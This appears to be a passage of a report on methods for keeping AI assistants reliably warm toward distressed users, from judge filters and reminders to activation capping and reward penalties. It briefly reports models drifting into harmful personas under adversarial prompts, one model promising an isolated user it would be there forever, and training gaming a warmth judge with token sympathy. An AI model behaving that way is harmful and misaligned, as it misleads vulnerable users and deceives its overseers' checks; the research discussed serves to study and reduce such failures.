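A more lasting objection is that determinism can repeat one bad reply for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people each open a new session with the words "I think people are just tired of me", and 1% of randomly drawn replies to that message are cold. With ordinary sampling, about ten people get a cold reply, and any of them who try again will almost certainly get a warmer one. With a fixed seed, all 1,000 get the same reply however often they try again, and there is a 1% chance that it is cold. The expected number of people who get a cold first reply is ten either way. The one advantage of a fixed seed is that the company could find the cold reply in testing and fix it.

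People seldom send exactly the same words after the same conversation, so determinism would change little for most of them. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, cite earlier work in which temperature 0 did not guarantee identical replies to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. A deterministic model could still consistently give a cooler reply to "Sister bailed again lol" than to "My sister cancelled on me again".

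Drift also occurs at temperature 0, when the software always chooses the most likely word. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) used this setting and had models play clients with invented personas in conversations of up to 20 messages. They asked each model about its client's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals, and found that the later answers drifted from the first ones. They reduced the drift by marking each earlier message in the conversation history as the model's own or its partner's. An ordinary assistant would probably gain less from this, because its software already labels messages that way.

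### Discarding cold replies

The software could instead have an LLM judge score each draft for warmth before the user sees it. If the score fell below the minimum, the software would discard the draft and generate another.

The result depends on the judge. Suppose that 1% of drafts are cold, and that the judge catches 80% of those but wrongly rejects 2% of the others. Then:

cold share of the replies shown = (0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

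The chance of getting at least one cold reply in 30 would fall from 26% to about 6%, and the software would generate only about 3% more drafts. That is a large improvement for a simple method, but the rate of cold replies would still be well above one in 3,000, the rate at which a user would have only a 1% chance of getting a cold reply in 30. The judge would have to catch about 97% of cold drafts to reach that rate.

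The filter works least well on the kinds of message that the model most often answers coldly. If half of the drafts answering a particular kind of message were cold, 17% of the replies shown would still be cold with the same judge. After two or three rejected drafts, it might be better to have the model rewrite the last one to include a sentence that acknowledges the user's feelings.

Most apps display words as the model generates them, but a filter has to hold back the reply until the judge has read all of it. A company could limit the delay by filtering only the replies to messages that show distress. It would also need to check safety separately, because a draft that plainly tells someone to call an ambulance might score low for warmth and be replaced by one that is gentler but less clear.

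A floor on warmth leaves most replies unchanged. Generating several drafts and always sending the warmest would change every reply, including those that were already kind enough, and would favour gushing drafts and any that the judge had overrated.

Neither method does much about drift, because every draft comes from the same drifted model. A warmth floor would also let through Qwen's promise to be with an isolated user forever, since the problem with that reply was not a lack of warmth.

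### Repeating the instructions

A reminder of how the model should behave is nearly as easy to add as a filter, and it directly counteracts drift. Ding and colleagues found that one reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's original manner in long coding sessions. Just before the test question, they inserted two short user messages, each followed by a scripted acknowledgement. In one, the user told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no "relational opinions about the user". In the other, the user asked for a one-line computer command and gave an example. Scores rose to near the top of the scale on nearly all of the 23 models, and the researchers did not detect the effect fading over the stretches they tested.

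The reminder may have succeeded partly because it matched the scoring criteria. The judge marked models down for stating preferences, and the reminder included a statement that the model had none. Even models that had barely drifted scored close to the maximum after the reminder, so Ding and colleagues regard it as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift. In four other tests of whether models kept to a required format, the reminder worked no better than a placebo with the same structure.

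The wording would also be a poor choice for someone in distress, because a model just reminded that it has no relational opinions about the user may well answer the message about the sister more coolly. A reminder meant to protect warmth would have to include an instruction to show care as well as to stay in the assistant's role, and Ding and colleagues didn't test one like that.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with ADHD describing the school day to a friend. Every four turns, four LLM judges rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. A steady character would keep roughly the same score throughout.

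| What the model received during the conversation | Average score at the first check | Average score at the end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions about the particular behaviours that had slipped | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

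The 87% covers only the period after the first reminders could take effect, so it overstates the result for the whole conversation, in which the score still fell by more than a quarter. Leins and colleagues also treat this comparison as exploratory. In that condition, a separate model used the ratings for each symptom to write two to four sentences about what to correct. For the other reminders, waiting until the score had dropped worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. Monitoring therefore seems to help mainly by showing what to correct.

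The fixed reminders wore off quickly. On average, scores fell by about 5 points from one check to the next when no reminder came between them, but hardly changed when one did. Leins and colleagues removed each reminder from the conversation after a single reply, which may be why the effect faded in their study but not in Ding and colleagues'.

A specific correction for an assistant might be, "Your last four replies opened with advice. Acknowledge what the user has told you before suggesting anything." The same system could correct drift in the other direction with "Stay kind, but don't promise to be there always." But the student is a character with symptoms to display, and nobody knows whether the result applies to kindness towards a distressed person.

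Careful prompting also has limits. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) restated the models' roles at every step of a conversation and regenerated any reply in which a model dropped its role. The models still contradicted their personas often enough that the researchers turned to training.

### Limiting activations

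A company with access to a model's activations can stop them from moving too far from their usual range. Lu and colleagues, who identified the Assistant Axis, call their method activation capping. At each chosen layer of the model, the software applies this formula to every token:

new activations = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the current activations, v is the axis, h·v is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. With the earlier example's axis of (0.8, 0.6) and a τ of 2.0, activations of (3, 1) have a position of 3.0, so the software leaves them unchanged. Activations of (1, 1) have a position of 1.4, which is 0.6 too low, so the software adds 0.6 times the axis. The result is (1.48, 1.36), which has a position of 2.0.

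Lu and colleagues tried different limits and layers on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best limit was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, and they applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They measured harm with 1,100 prompts that push a model into a harmful persona. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests. They included one of these, the emotional intelligence test EQ-Bench, because they suspected that capping might weaken such skills.

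These numbers come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the model, which are very different from emotional conversations. For emotional conversations, the evidence consists of a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping switched on. With the isolated user, Qwen still offered emotional support but also encouraged contact with other people. With the user who wanted to leave the world behind, Llama recognised signs of serious distress instead of endorsing the wish. The users were simulated and their messages were fixed, so they couldn't react to the new replies. A real person who had grown used to Qwen's intimacy might have been upset by the more reserved replies.

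Capping applied from the first message might prevent that problem, since the intimacy would have less chance to develop. It might also reduce the drop in warmth when a new session begins. But it wouldn't guarantee a kind reply, because the axis doesn't measure warmth. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models, and they describe using the method in real products as an open challenge.

Other directions inside a model may be closer to warmth. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The method takes a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and automatically finds a matching direction in the model's activations. Developers can then monitor the trait, strengthen it by adding a multiple of the vector, or weaken it by subtracting one. They can also add the vector while training the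 model on new data. Fitting the data then requires less of a shift in that direction, which helps prevent unwanted personality changes.

Monitoring a vector for warmth could in principle give early warning that an assistant was becoming colder or too intimate. Adding the same amount of the vector to every reply would raise average warmth but might not reduce the variation. Setting a minimum position along the vector, as in capping, would be closer to a warmth floor. Stronger steering also tends to reduce general ability, as Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training*, and their steered models sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent text.

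### Why rewarding average warmth is not enough

Training can change how likely a model is to give each reply, so the model would need less correction while it runs. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a judge or another program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Rewarding warmth can raise the average score without preventing the cold replies, which matter most. Four replies that score 8, 8, 8 and 8 for warmth have the same average as four that score 10, 10, 10 and 2.

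A floor penalty separates them. With a floor of 6, the reward for a reply that scores w is:

reward = w − max(0, 6 − w)

The four 8s are all above the floor, so their average reward stays at 8. The reply that scores 2 is 4 points below the floor, so its reward drops to −2 and its group's average drops to (10 + 10 + 10 − 2) ÷ 4 = 7, the same as for four replies that score 7. A company that considers one very cold reply worse than four 7s could triple the penalty, which would lower the second group's average to 5.

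If cold replies are rare, the penalty needs a much larger multiplier. Suppose 99 replies score 8 and one scores 2. Replacing the cold reply with another 8 would raise the average reward by 0.06 without the penalty and 0.10 with it. The model could gain as much by making every reply 0.1 points warmer.

Rarity also makes cold replies hard to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it during training. If 1% of replies are cold and the model generates eight replies to each message, about 8% of messages will yield a cold reply to learn from. If only 0.1% of replies are cold, fewer than 1% of messages will yield one.

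Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write low-scoring replies that the main model might plausibly produce, and trained the main model to make those replies less likely. In a toy experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens. Standard training soon did little more to reduce offensive completions, but the new method kept reducing them with almost no drop in the average score. Zhao and colleagues then used 20,000 prompts with two larger models, though these were tiny by current standards (135 million and 1 billion parameters). The new method generally gave a better balance between raising the average score and reducing rare bad replies, although it updated the main model only half as often.

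For warmth, the second model would have to become skilled at being cold to people who are upset. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable model of this kind could do serious harm if it leaked. They also expect the search to be harder when the main model already gives few bad replies, and leading assistants may well be cold only rarely.

### Penalising low scores or penalising variance

The trainer could instead penalise the variance of a group of replies. The two penalties favour different behaviour, as these invented scores show.

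| Scores of four replies | Average | Average after the floor penalty | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| 10, 10, 6, 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A variance penalty alone doesn't penalise the last group, in which every reply is cool, but it does penalise the third group, in which every reply reaches the floor. The floor penalty applies to each reply separately and doesn't restrict variation above 6. No experiment has settled whether coldness itself or the change from warm to cool does the harm, so it's unclear which penalty would protect users better. The floor seems the safer choice for now because it can't reward a model for being uniformly cold.

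A variance penalty can also discourage unusual kindness. Suppose four replies score 7, 7, 7 and 10, so the average is 7.75. If the penalty subtracts the squared distance from the average from each score, the three 7s drop to about 6.4 and the 10 drops to about 4.9. Training would then make the kindest reply less likely.

Prabhune and colleagues used a similar penalty with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each reply with the average of its group. They grouped prompts that meant the same thing, such as requests for advice that differed only in whether the writer was a boy or a girl, and rewarded a small Llama model for answers that were helpful and similarly informative. The trained model varied less than the original when recommending jobs and investments. The study measured the amount of information, not tone, but the same design would suit warmth. A group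 could contain several wordings of the message about the sister, with and without spelling mistakes. It shouldn't also include a message about a bereavement, which ought to get a different tone.

When a model is trained with GRPO, each reply needs its own penalty. If every reply in a group loses the same amount for the group's variance, the loss cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and the model learns nothing from it.

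### Training a persona to last

Scoring single replies can't teach a model to stay steady for an hour, so Abdulhai and colleagues trained on whole conversations. They had models play a patient, a student or a chat partner, each with a written persona, in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. After each line, an LLM judge decided whether it fitted the persona, and that decision became the reward. In the mental health conversations, a consistent patient with depression stayed plausibly depressed instead of recovering after a few kind words.

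The training raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's lines that were consistent by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in the student role and 37.6% in the patient role, relative to the untrained model. Consistency also stayed high in the longer conversations, which is good evidence that training can reduce drift. For the patient role, the judge agreed with human raters on 88% of decisions about whether a line fitted the persona, while human raters agreed with each other 75% of the time.

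However, Abdulhai and colleagues trained the simulated patient and left the model in the therapist's role unchanged. They acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone. That would be a serious fault in training an assistant, which ought to soften its tone when someone mentions a death. The reward is also an average over lines, so one jarring reply in 20 would lower it by only 5 percentage points.

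Maiya and colleagues trained the assistant itself. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a "loving" one that validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support. The training then had two stages:

1. A larger model wrote replies with the statements in its instructions, and the smaller model learned to prefer these to its own ordinary replies.
2. The smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on the results.

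The researchers applied this to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When they told the models to stop role-playing and be themselves, the trained personas generally persisted better than those created by instructions or steering. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual manner, and the trained model continued after the user wrote, "Tell me more." The researchers then used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama after both training stages, compared with 0.79 after the first alone, and 0.86 compared with 0.66 for Qwen. This suggests that training can help a model return to its intended manner after a reply that departs from it, such as a randomly cool one.

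The method might also soften refusals and updates. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied, "I can't help with that." The caring version also refused, but gently suggested healthier approaches. Training on the loving persona made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their preferences for about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. A company might therefore make switches between models less jarring by using the same statements for each new model, or for the model that takes over sensitive conversations. Maiya and colleagues didn't test this or measure how much the warmth of replies varied between runs.

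*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a newer method that aims to reduce drift by adjusting the model's internal representation of the persona. At each turn of a simulated conversation, the method moves this representation towards the correct answer and away from incorrect ones. It therefore needs a known correct answer to each question, which is easier to write when the question is about a character's opinions than when someone in distress needs a good reply.

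### What could go wrong

A variance penalty would encourage a model to become steady by repeating itself, since the easiest way to avoid cold replies is to open every one with "I'm so sorry you're going through this". AI replies to distressed people already tend to follow a template, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite other research in which models repeated phrases and overused certain words. Zhao and colleagues followed the common practice of reducing the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour, which helps to keep its text fluent and varied. If this penalty is too strong, however, the model would also keep its original cold replies. A company could also check whole conversations for repeated comforting phrases, which a judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect.

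Training can also exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives high marks for any expression of sympathy, the model may learn to add one to an otherwise brusque reply, which will raise its scores but make little difference to users. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same measure for the reward and the main test, though human raters who checked ten of the resulting conversations supported the result. For warmth, it would be safer to train with one judge, test with another from a different company, and have people read the lowest-scoring replies and a random sample of the rest.

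The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training has little or no effect on general ability, but their results for the loving persona are mixed. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. Llama and Gemma lost little or nothing on TruthfulQA.

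Shi and colleagues, who questioned whether warmth itself makes models less accurate, also trained three models to match their tone to the task. On mathematics problems, Qwen's score rose from 83% to 91%, but Llama's fell from 39% to 30% and DeepSeek's from 82% to 65%. Because the same training can apparently help one model and harm another, a company that trains for steadier warmth would have to retest every model's accuracy, including on questions from users who are sad or mistaken.
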